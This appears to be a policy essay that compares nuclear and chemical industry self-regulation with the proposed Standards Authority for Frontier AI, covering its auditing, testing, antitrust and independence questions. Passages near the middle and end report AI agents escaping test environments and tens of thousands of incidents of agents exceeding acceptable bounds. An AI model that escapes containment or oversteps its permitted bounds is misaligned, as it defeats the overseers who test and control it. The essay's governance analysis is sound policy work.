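INPO's clearest confrontation with a member was over Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a long letter about the plant to a committee of the company's board. Austin, a Philadelphia Electric executive, forwarded the letter to the NRC, so outsiders can read it (Austin 1988).

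INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant the worst grade, and Pate complained to the company's chief executive about its defensive attitude. In October 1986 they saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.

The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting this order, but according to Pate's letter, six General Electric engineers prompted it by reporting the operators to the NRC after managers failed to act. The company had hired the engineers to make its operators more professional. INPO had repeatedly warned about weak supervision, but it learned the worst details only after the shutdown. Witnesses in the company's own investigation described rubber-band fights, video games and a time when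 everyone in the control room was asleep.

The commission writes that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom stayed open for more than a year after receiving the first one. The rule may have come later, or INPO may have been less willing to apply it in 1986.

INPO was much more forceful after the NRC acted. At the company's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry, who objected that senior managers would not accept responsibility. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's approach had not fundamentally changed. Inspectors gave the plant another rating of 5 in September. When the company refused to show INPO its internal investigation, Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and an INPO manager read the file in December.

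In his letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He sent copies for every director and asked the chief executive to share the letter with the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives later lost their jobs, according to the oil spill commission.

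None of the AI bodies is known to have put this much pressure on a member. INPO's staff bypassed a member's executives, demanded evidence the company wanted to withhold, and asked for changes in its leadership. But the NRC had already closed the plant, and in September 1987 it had publicly rejected the company's claim that the problems were confined to the site. The other utilities probably also wanted INPO to act. So the case shows that staff could defy one powerful member, but leaves open whether they could defy most of their board.

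### Secrecy and the missing comparison

INPO's secrecy encourages candour, as the Frontier Model Forum's confidential exchange does, and other plants can learn from anonymous reports. However, people who live near a plant graded 4 don't learn its grade, and researchers cannot check whether INPO grades consistently. Such a check would be valuable, because INPO gave Peach Bottom a better grade shortly before the plant's shutdown.

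This secrecy is less troubling than the Forum's, because the insurer and the NRC could learn enough to act. Bill Reilly, co-chair of the oil spill commission, had a similar idea for drilling. Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reports that his panel was considering evaluations that would go to insurers and government regulators.

It is harder to establish how much INPO improved safety. Over three decades, plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the commission reports that its measure of collective radiation fell sixfold. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Ellis and Pate told the commission self-regulation had transformed the industry. Rees also considered self-regulation a surprising success. But Ellis and Pate had both led INPO, and interviews cannot separate its effect from that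 of stricter regulation, new equipment or the utilities' fear of another accident.

Every utility with a reactor belonged to INPO, so we can't compare members with non-members to see what would have happened without it. That comparison is possible in the chemical industry, where some companies did not join the self-policing program.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian companies started Responsible Care the following year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted it in October 1989. The association had a public relations problem as well as a safety problem, as the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without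 Sanctions*). Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt Responsible Care. The program had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less office paper.

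No outsider checked, either. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to follow the codes. It relied on executives of leading companies to press the laggards, much as INPO did, but chemical executives had only their competitors' self-assessments to go on, whereas INPO's chief executives had an inspection team's findings. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had already identified weaknesses in the programme, including the difficulty of getting companies to act together.

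### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the US government's inventory of toxic releases, to which factories must report. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were members by 1996. Members were generally large and owned about a third of the plants.

Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox weighted each one according to the smallest spill that companies must report as an emergency. This is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a year, and compared its actual emissions with that estimate.

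Members were dirtier than comparable companies, and after 1990 they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies had changed status, so this test could easily have missed an effect. The safest conclusion is that members improved no faster than non-members.

A comparison with the years before 1990 supports the same conclusion. Non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after Responsible Care began, compared with about two for members. One possible explanation is that the programme drew campaigners' attention to companies that had not joined.

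Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so members were improving too. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier in these results. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

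### Why dirty companies join

Adverse selection occurs when the companies with the most to hide are the most eager to join. Suppose, for example, that membership costs each company $1 million a year and cuts its expected costs from lawsuits and protests by a quarter.

| Company | Expected cost outside | Saving at a quarter | Saving at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | $2 million | $0.5 million | $0.2 million |
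| Average | $6 million | $1.5 million | $0.6 million |
| Dirty | $12 million | $3 million | $1.2 million |

The average and dirty companies join, and the clean one stays out. If the dirty company then has accidents, the public trusts the badge less, and membership may reduce costs by only a tenth. The average company now saves less than its fee, so it leaves, and the dirty company is the only member left.

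King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to belong, but that clean ones did not leave in noticeable numbers. It isn't necessarily bad for a safety programme to attract poor performers, since they have the most to learn. But if nobody checks whether they learn it, a member can benefit from belonging without paying for the improvements, a problem economists call moral hazard.

INPO avoided adverse selection by getting every utility to join. It reduced moral hazard by sending inspectors.

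### A better test of the effect

If dirty companies are more likely to join, simply comparing members with non-members can make a useful programme look harmful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. Their data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001.

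*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study, explains the idea. If local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join Responsible Care, Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes part of the programme for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. If the programme works, pollution there should fall. For companies with only one plant, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used other factors, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

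They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. A company that felt protected by its membership might well have put less effort into reducing pollution.

The size of the increase is uncertain. The earlier version, with fewer plants, found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in some calculations and no clear effect in others. The method would also fail if Dow learned a way to reduce pollution in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana, though Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for such problems. More importantly, neither version, nor King and Lenox's study, found the overall reduction in pollution that the programme was supposed to bring about.

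Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the statistical method. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, so companies have more to lose from explosions than from routine emissions. Shared advice may be enough when a company already wants the result.

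### Outside certification

The trade association, which became the American Chemistry Council, reformed the programme in the early 2000s. It replaced the codes with a management system and required outside certification from 2005. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King and Lenox's research some of the credit for the reform, citing a federal report. This is an example of outsiders helping to change a joint body's rules by publishing evidence about its members.

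However, certification has not had a measurable effect on pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' and non-members' emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible difference due to the new requirement. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found that members' accident records did not improve significantly more than non-members' after 2005.

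These findings do not rule out a small benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare. But they suggest that an outside check alone is not enough. Certifiers presumably checked whether a company had a proper management system, which it can have without reducing its pollution. INPO's inspectors watched people operate a plant, and a bad grade had consequences for its owner.

### What made INPO stricter

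King and Lenox, drawing partly on Rees, give three reasons for INPO's greater success: fewer companies, less economic competition between them and a government regulator in the background. The first two probably made it easier for utilities to be frank with one another. A utility could let a neighbour's engineers into its control room with little fear of losing customers to that neighbour. There were more chemical companies, and they made very different products, so their executives had less reason to share secrets and were less able to judge one another's plants.

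The industries also differed in how much one company's failure would hurt the rest. Another accident like Three Mile Island might have closed even careful utilities' reactors. Bhopal damaged the reputation of every chemical company, but customers still needed chemicals. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion without changing what the members do. The Chemical Manufacturers Association was well suited to this because it was founded to protect companies from harmful regulation.

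The oil industry had a similar problem. The oil spill commission found that the American Petroleum Institute's role as a lobbyist compromised its work on safety standards. People in the industry complained that these standards increasingly reflected what almost every operator could easily achieve.

Frontier AI developers, like nuclear utilities, are few, and only a handful of companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. They also build similar systems, so their engineers could understand one another's problems. But they compete much more directly than utilities did. An INPO-style inspection would let a rival's employees see how a company trains and protects its models, so a joint inspection body for AI would probably need a larger permanent staff and fewer people on loan. The Forum's 2025 revenue of $3 million could not pay for that staff, and INPO's budget in 2010 was 33 times as large.

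The fates of AI developers are less clearly linked than those of nuclear utilities. A catastrophe caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them, but a smaller failure might only send that company's customers to competitors, who would then have less reason to prevent it. The case for strict self-policing is therefore strongest for accidents so serious that governments would restrict careful and careless companies alike.

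Much of the outside pressure that made INPO's advice hard to ignore is also missing for AI developers. The Forum's published terms do not provide for an insurer that charges more after a bad assessment, and CAISI's voluntary arrangements with developers give it no power comparable to the NRC's power to close a plant. Outside groups such as METR can investigate and publish, and King and Lenox thought informed outsiders might supply the discipline that trade associations lack. But Peach Bottom's managers resisted INPO's informed criticism for years, and did not replace the people at the top until the NRC had shut the plant.

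## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

During 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three founders of the Frontier Model Forum, planned a second joint body that would set rules for developers, which the Forum does not do. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. On 24 September The Information reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. In early December there was still no public sign that it had launched.

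OpenAI has confirmed the collaboration, The Straits Times reported, but nearly everything else about the authority, including its name, comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026) relayed The Information's report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* for the news site TNW, which had not verified it. 李 summarized it at greater length in Chinese in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* for the financial site Wallstreetcn. These articles agree, but this does little to confirm the details because they share a source.

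### From a public watchdog to a private one

The plan began with a proposal for a government-supervised body. On 14 July, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably only a few years away. He wanted a board of independent technical experts to review the most advanced models, with federal agencies and national laboratories helping to write the tests. Industry would pay for the staff and computing power, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

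Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, taking part would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States. Hassabis told Axios that he also wanted the body to be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

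Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis and his main rivals, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, broadly agreed on outside testing before release and on an American-led body that could limit access to dangerous systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also had an immediate commercial reason to want such a body. In June the US government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily. OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies called these interventions excessive. A regulator with known tests and a 30-day limit would have been easier to plan for than improvised interventions.

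The White House was working on a similar plan. According to unnamed people quoted by Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a regulator that would report to the SEC, as the brokers' self-regulator FINRA does. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July. The proposal left open what the regulator would test, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. The SEC oversees securities markets, so it would have needed new staff to judge whether a test of an AI model's biological or hacking skills was sound.

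Stan writes that this plan stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The summary by 李 gives the cause as public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Both may be right, since their objections could have led officials to back away. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

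The three companies were already talking when Amodei published an essay in mid-September calling for coordination on safety, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. So his essay didn't start the project, though it made the idea better known.

The three founders reportedly asked for federal oversight and did not get it. This counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, in which companies invent a private body to escape a public one. But the plan that survived is the part of Hassabis's proposal that is easiest for them to accept. It has no federal supervisor, and no law would make voluntary participation mandatory. The White House's reported instruction also lets three competitors write the first draft of rules that the government may later adopt.

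### What the authority would do

The authority would have four main functions, according to 李:

- It would support testing by third parties before developers release a model.
- It would write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made.
- It would accredit independent auditing organisations and individual auditors.

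The rules on incidents could fill a gap left by the Forum, whose exchange has no separate category for a developer's own accidents. The law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents had escaped test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds. With so many incidents, the definition of a reportable incident matters more than the duty to report. A narrow definition might cover only cases that journalists would have found anyway, and a very broad one would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones.

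The third function is the least demanding, at least at first. If the authority starts from promises the founders have already made, its first rules will match their existing policies. Those rules could still be useful, because a vague promise to test a model thoroughly is much harder to evade once someone has specified which tests to run and what result is bad enough to delay a release. But they would be weak evidence that the authority's staff had chosen their own subjects.

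Accreditation could be the most important of the four. An auditor who depends on a developer for future work has a reason to be lenient, and accreditation alone does not remove that reason. Suppose the authority accredits five auditors, who would reject a doubtful model with probabilities of 90, 80, 70, 50 and 20 percent. If the authority assigns one at random, the chance of rejection is 62 percent. If the developer knows their reputations and chooses the most lenient, the chance is 20 percent. The stricter auditors would also lose business, so after a few years they may become more lenient or close.

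Anthropic, one of the founders, has already proposed a remedy. In June 2026 it published a framework for what governments should require of frontier developers (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would require each developer to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to that developer. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that it would also have evaluators rated and assigned to companies, to stop "evaluator shopping". Anthropic proposed this for a public system, but a private authority could adopt it without waiting for a law.

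### Would it test models itself?

As of September, the working group had not decided whether the authority should run safety and capability tests. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing office, already does some of this work, but some members of the group reportedly thought it lacked the resources for the thorough testing that frontier models now require. Some wanted the authority to run tests in addition to CAISI's. Members had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work or whether their work would overlap.

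The worry about CAISI is reasonable. Capacity's *Global AI leadership shakeup* reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned three months after his appointment, and it is hard to build expertise in an office that keeps changing directors. More testing would also be welcome, since different testers find different faults.

The authority could weaken CAISI, because a developer with a bad result from CAISI could point to a better one from the authority and say that experts disagree. The companies could avoid this by agreeing to publish both results, or by letting CAISI see everything the authority finds. They could also give CAISI more money, staff or computing time, if the law allows it, though that would make a public office partly dependent on the companies it tests.

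Elon Musk has suggested another arrangement, in which competing laboratories test one another's models before release. Competitors would have the skills and a motive to look hard for faults. They would also learn a lot about an unreleased product, and each would know that the company it criticised would soon be testing one of its models in turn.

### Who would be covered

The first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of openly released models, according to 李. They could come under the authority's standards later if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The founders had not decided who could join.

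Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially those that release their models openly. The risk depends on where the authority sets its threshold for testing and what it requires above that threshold. If the threshold is high, only the founders would have to pay for tests, so they would mainly be binding themselves. A low threshold would also expose smaller companies to costs that Google would hardly notice. In either case, a company with no vote on the threshold would have reason to suspect the motive behind it.

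Another objection concerns safety. Developers cannot recall openly released models, so testing them before release matters at least as much as testing the founders' own models, which run on servers the founders can switch off. Some of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies. One of these companies, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July as a cheaper rival to systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has little apparent reason to submit to an association of three American competitors.

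### The people considered to lead it

By late September the founders were discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The table lists the names in 李's summary. The names all come from unnamed sources, who said the working group had not approached some of these people and some may no longer have been under consideration.

| Person | Background | Role under discussion |
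|---|---|---|
| Sriram Krishnan | Former AI policy adviser to President Trump | Leadership |
| Arati Prabhakar | Head of the White House science office under President Biden | Leadership |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former US secretary of state | Leadership |
| David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and investor | Leadership |
| Beth Barnes | Founder and chief executive of METR | Scientific adviser |
| Paul Christiano | Director of the OpenAI Foundation and adviser to CAISI | Scientific adviser |

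Unlike the Forum's directors, the four candidates for the leadership are not executives at founding companies. Krishnan and Prabhakar served presidents of opposite parties, and Rice is well known abroad. The founders seem to have wanted someone politicians would listen to. Such a person could also embarrass the founders by resigning publicly. But fame does not give a chief executive the right to see a model or publish a result, and the list of candidates does not show who could dismiss the chief executive.

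The two possible scientific advisers know the subject well, but both would have conflicts of interest. Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, so he would not be independent of the founders. Barnes is chief executive of METR, which has published critical work on developers, including an investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. But METR might also want accreditation from the authority, in which case Barnes could step aside from decisions about it. The adviser's influence would depend on whether the board had to respond to the advice or could ignore it.

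### How much of FINRA is left

The founders reportedly took FINRA as their model. The comparison is fairly unflattering.

| Feature | FINRA | The authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires brokers to belong | Undecided, with no law requiring anyone to join |
| Rules | The SEC reviews them and can change them | No government oversight |
| Sanctions | Fines and expulsion | Not set out |
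| Board | Public governors outnumber industry representatives | Not reported |
| Funding | Industry | Not reported, though Hassabis proposed that industry should pay |

The founders could copy the board and the sanctions on their own by giving outsiders a majority and signing contracts to pay fines, which a court might enforce. But they cannot make membership compulsory or give a federal agency the power to approve their rules. Without compulsory membership and federal approval, expulsion is a mild punishment, because an expelled developer could keep selling its models.

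Customers might apply some of the missing pressure. If banks, insurers or government departments bought only from developers in good standing, a company that left the authority would lose sales, much as a utility that left the nuclear operators' institute would have put its insurance at risk. None of the September reports describes such an arrangement.

In a July paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, three experts identified five problems that would remain even if the AI body took FINRA's form and a federal agency supervised it. They consider these problems harder than the choice of form. Their first concern about independence is funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which undermined public trust in the ratings. A developer that funds its own evaluator is in much the same position.

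The proposed remedy is to separate three kinds of work from the outset, each with its own organisations and funding. Only neutral sources outside the industry would pay for the first, writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Companies could pay for the second, building shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. The third is evaluation. This is stricter than the arrangement at FINRA, where brokers' money supports both the rules and their enforcement.

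The principle is good but difficult to apply. Writing specifications costs less than testing, so foundations or governments could probably afford it, but many people who know enough to write them work for the developers or hope to. Shared tools are not entirely neutral either. If companies pay only for tools that test single answers, nobody will have the tools to examine how thousands of agents behave together.

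The other problems raised in the paper would be harder for a body without government involvement:

- A tester that can see every leading developer's unreleased models becomes a prime target for spies, and some of its findings could be dangerous to publish. A private body would need help from intelligence agencies to protect itself, and might come to depend on them.
- Allied governments would be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. The public might also distrust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.
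- Developers now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and can refuse it.
- There is no settled science of testing frontier models. A model can also change after it receives a certificate, so the certificate may describe a product that no longer exists.

The last problem gives whoever writes the standards a great deal of freedom. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted a related weakness in a proposal OpenAI published in June, which covered preemption (federal law overriding state law) fully but gave much less detail on how to measure danger, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessing. The institute thought most of what would make the system work did not yet exist. The planned authority would work on these missing pieces. If Congress later passes a law that refers to accepted industry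 standards, the authority will have written much of that law's content.

### Safety agreement or cartel?

Competitors who agree on common rules risk breaking antitrust law. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let them coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. According to Fladgate, he warned that people could see this as "moat digging", in which leading companies protect themselves from newcomers.

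The Nasdaq dealers' pricing convention supports his suspicion. Competitors who meet regularly for a respectable purpose can easily develop an understanding of this kind.

Who gains from coordination depends on what the companies agree to. A shared method of testing for biological dangers leaves them free to compete on everything else. It affects competition mainly through its cost, which burdens small companies most. An agreement about the speed of development limits competition directly. If every company slows down by the same proportion, the leader keeps its lead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar complaint, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Karpf accepts that commercial pressure can produce a race to the bottom, but doubts that the competitors should police it.

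In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers commit not to cross fixed, common limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Altman said he hoped the field would agree. Such limits would stop the leading companies first and let the others catch up, so they would do little to protect the leaders' position, though they might suit a company that expected to fall behind.

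The case for an antitrust waiver is also serious, and the Forum has already asked for clearer guidance on what its members may share. Companies that fear prosecution will keep their standards vague and leave out anything about the pace of development, which may be the most important subject. The obvious compromise is a waiver for agreements that a public agency has approved and can cancel. The plan reported in September includes no such agency, so the antitrust problem gives the authority's founders a practical reason to return to the oversight they originally wanted.

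### Acting before Congress does

The developers' best argument for starting now is that nobody else is doing this work on a national scale. In November 2026 federal policy still relied mostly on voluntary, industry-led safeguards. Tam's *United States* explains that members of both parties had introduced bills to require audits, incident reports and testing before release, but none had become law. Some states have moved faster. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require yearly independent audits, but only from 2028.

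Meanwhile, developers' agents were breaking out of test environments. If the authority had opened on schedule, it could have spent most of 2027 trying audit methods, and a state or federal regulator could then have adopted the ones that worked. Waiting for Congress would have meant starting the same work later, with more capable models.

According to 李, an unnamed person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought that such an organisation would not necessarily solve the problem of governing AI, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to respond to public concern. The founders' decision to set up a second body suggests that they too found the Forum insufficient. Stan adds that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI that September, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea of AI companies policing themselves.

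The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since the founders can act early without acting alone. The most important thing is how they treat later legislation. If they cite the authority as a reason for Congress to wait, or for federal law to override stricter state laws, the sceptics will have been right about its purpose. The case for an early start becomes much stronger if the founders support a law that would take over the authority's functions.

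By the end of November one of the three had done roughly that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and limits on the pace of development. Government agencies or licensed third parties would do the testing, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. He also opposed using a federal law to stop states from going further on safety.

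The essay makes it harder for Anthropic to present the authority as a substitute for law. It does not commit Google or OpenAI, and it does not satisfy critics such as Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes a post in which Casar said he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do so. But the proposal does suggest a useful role for the authority. If a law relies on licensed testers, someone must decide who qualifies, and the authority could develop the criteria before handing that decision to a public agency.

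### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

The authority would also have to fit in with two other voluntary arrangements. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. On 3 December they met government officials and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

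Meta and Nvidia signed, although their chief executives had reportedly helped to stop the federal regulator. The accord requires less of them than the regulator would have, because each company chooses its own auditor and reports to its own board. Unless the authority opens in December and works extremely fast, six companies will have hired auditors before anyone has accredited one. The authority could then be deciding whether to approve auditors its founders already employ, and refusing one would be an early and fairly clear sign of independence.

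In the other arrangement, evaluators embedded in a company get employee-level access. Anthropic promised this in September, and OpenAI then did the same. By the end of November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. He wants the law to require them at all frontier companies, in a system resembling bank supervision.

Evaluators seem to be getting less access than promised. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies with letting evaluators in but says they don't give them the full access an employee would have, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. An outsider who can read everything could take valuable methods to a competitor, but limiting access means the company still decides what the evaluator sees. The authority could help by writing one access agreement for all its members,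 with penalties for leaking and a short list of what a company may withhold. If each founder negotiates its own terms, the rest will follow the least generous.

### Signs of independence in the first year

The authority may have no reason to confront a member in its first year, so the best early evidence of whether it sets its own agenda will be the terms its founders gave it. Outsiders could see several of these terms if the authority published its bylaws and standard contracts.

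- **Appointments.** Independent directors should have a majority, and the founders should not be able to choose or remove them alone. Directors should also have to disclose new ties and wait before taking a job with a member, which would guard against the composition drift that worries FINRA's critics.
- **Money.** Founders could commit several years of funding that they cannot withdraw after a dispute or on leaving. Using money from outside the industry to write the standards would be better still.
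- **Access.** Members' contracts should guarantee access to frontier models, including those used only inside the company. If staff have to ask again before each release, a member can punish them for the previous report.
- **Publication.** Staff should be able to publish a named company's result without its approval, after removing details that would help an attacker. Companies could have a fixed period to reply.
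- **Auditors.** The authority, and not the developer, should assign auditors or at least draw up a short list for each audit.
- **Coverage.** A published capability threshold should apply equally to founders and outsiders. The authority should explain any decision to exempt a model that exceeds it.

The terms on access and publication matter most, because even a board with an independent majority can do little if it cannot examine the models or report what it finds. The founders would also give up the most by granting these terms, so their agreement would be a stronger sign of independence than the appointment of a distinguished chair.

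The Authority's first rules will also provide some evidence of its independence. A rule on how companies use unreleased models internally, or on how they report agents that escape a test, would affect the founders' conduct. Outsiders would learn little from a rule that only restated the Forum's advice on biological and cyber threats. The first target of the Authority's public criticism may also be informative, but a harsh report on Meta or a Chinese developer would not hurt the founders, and one on OpenAI might please Google and Anthropic. The clearest sign of independence would be a requirement that all three founders had opposed in public and then obeyed.
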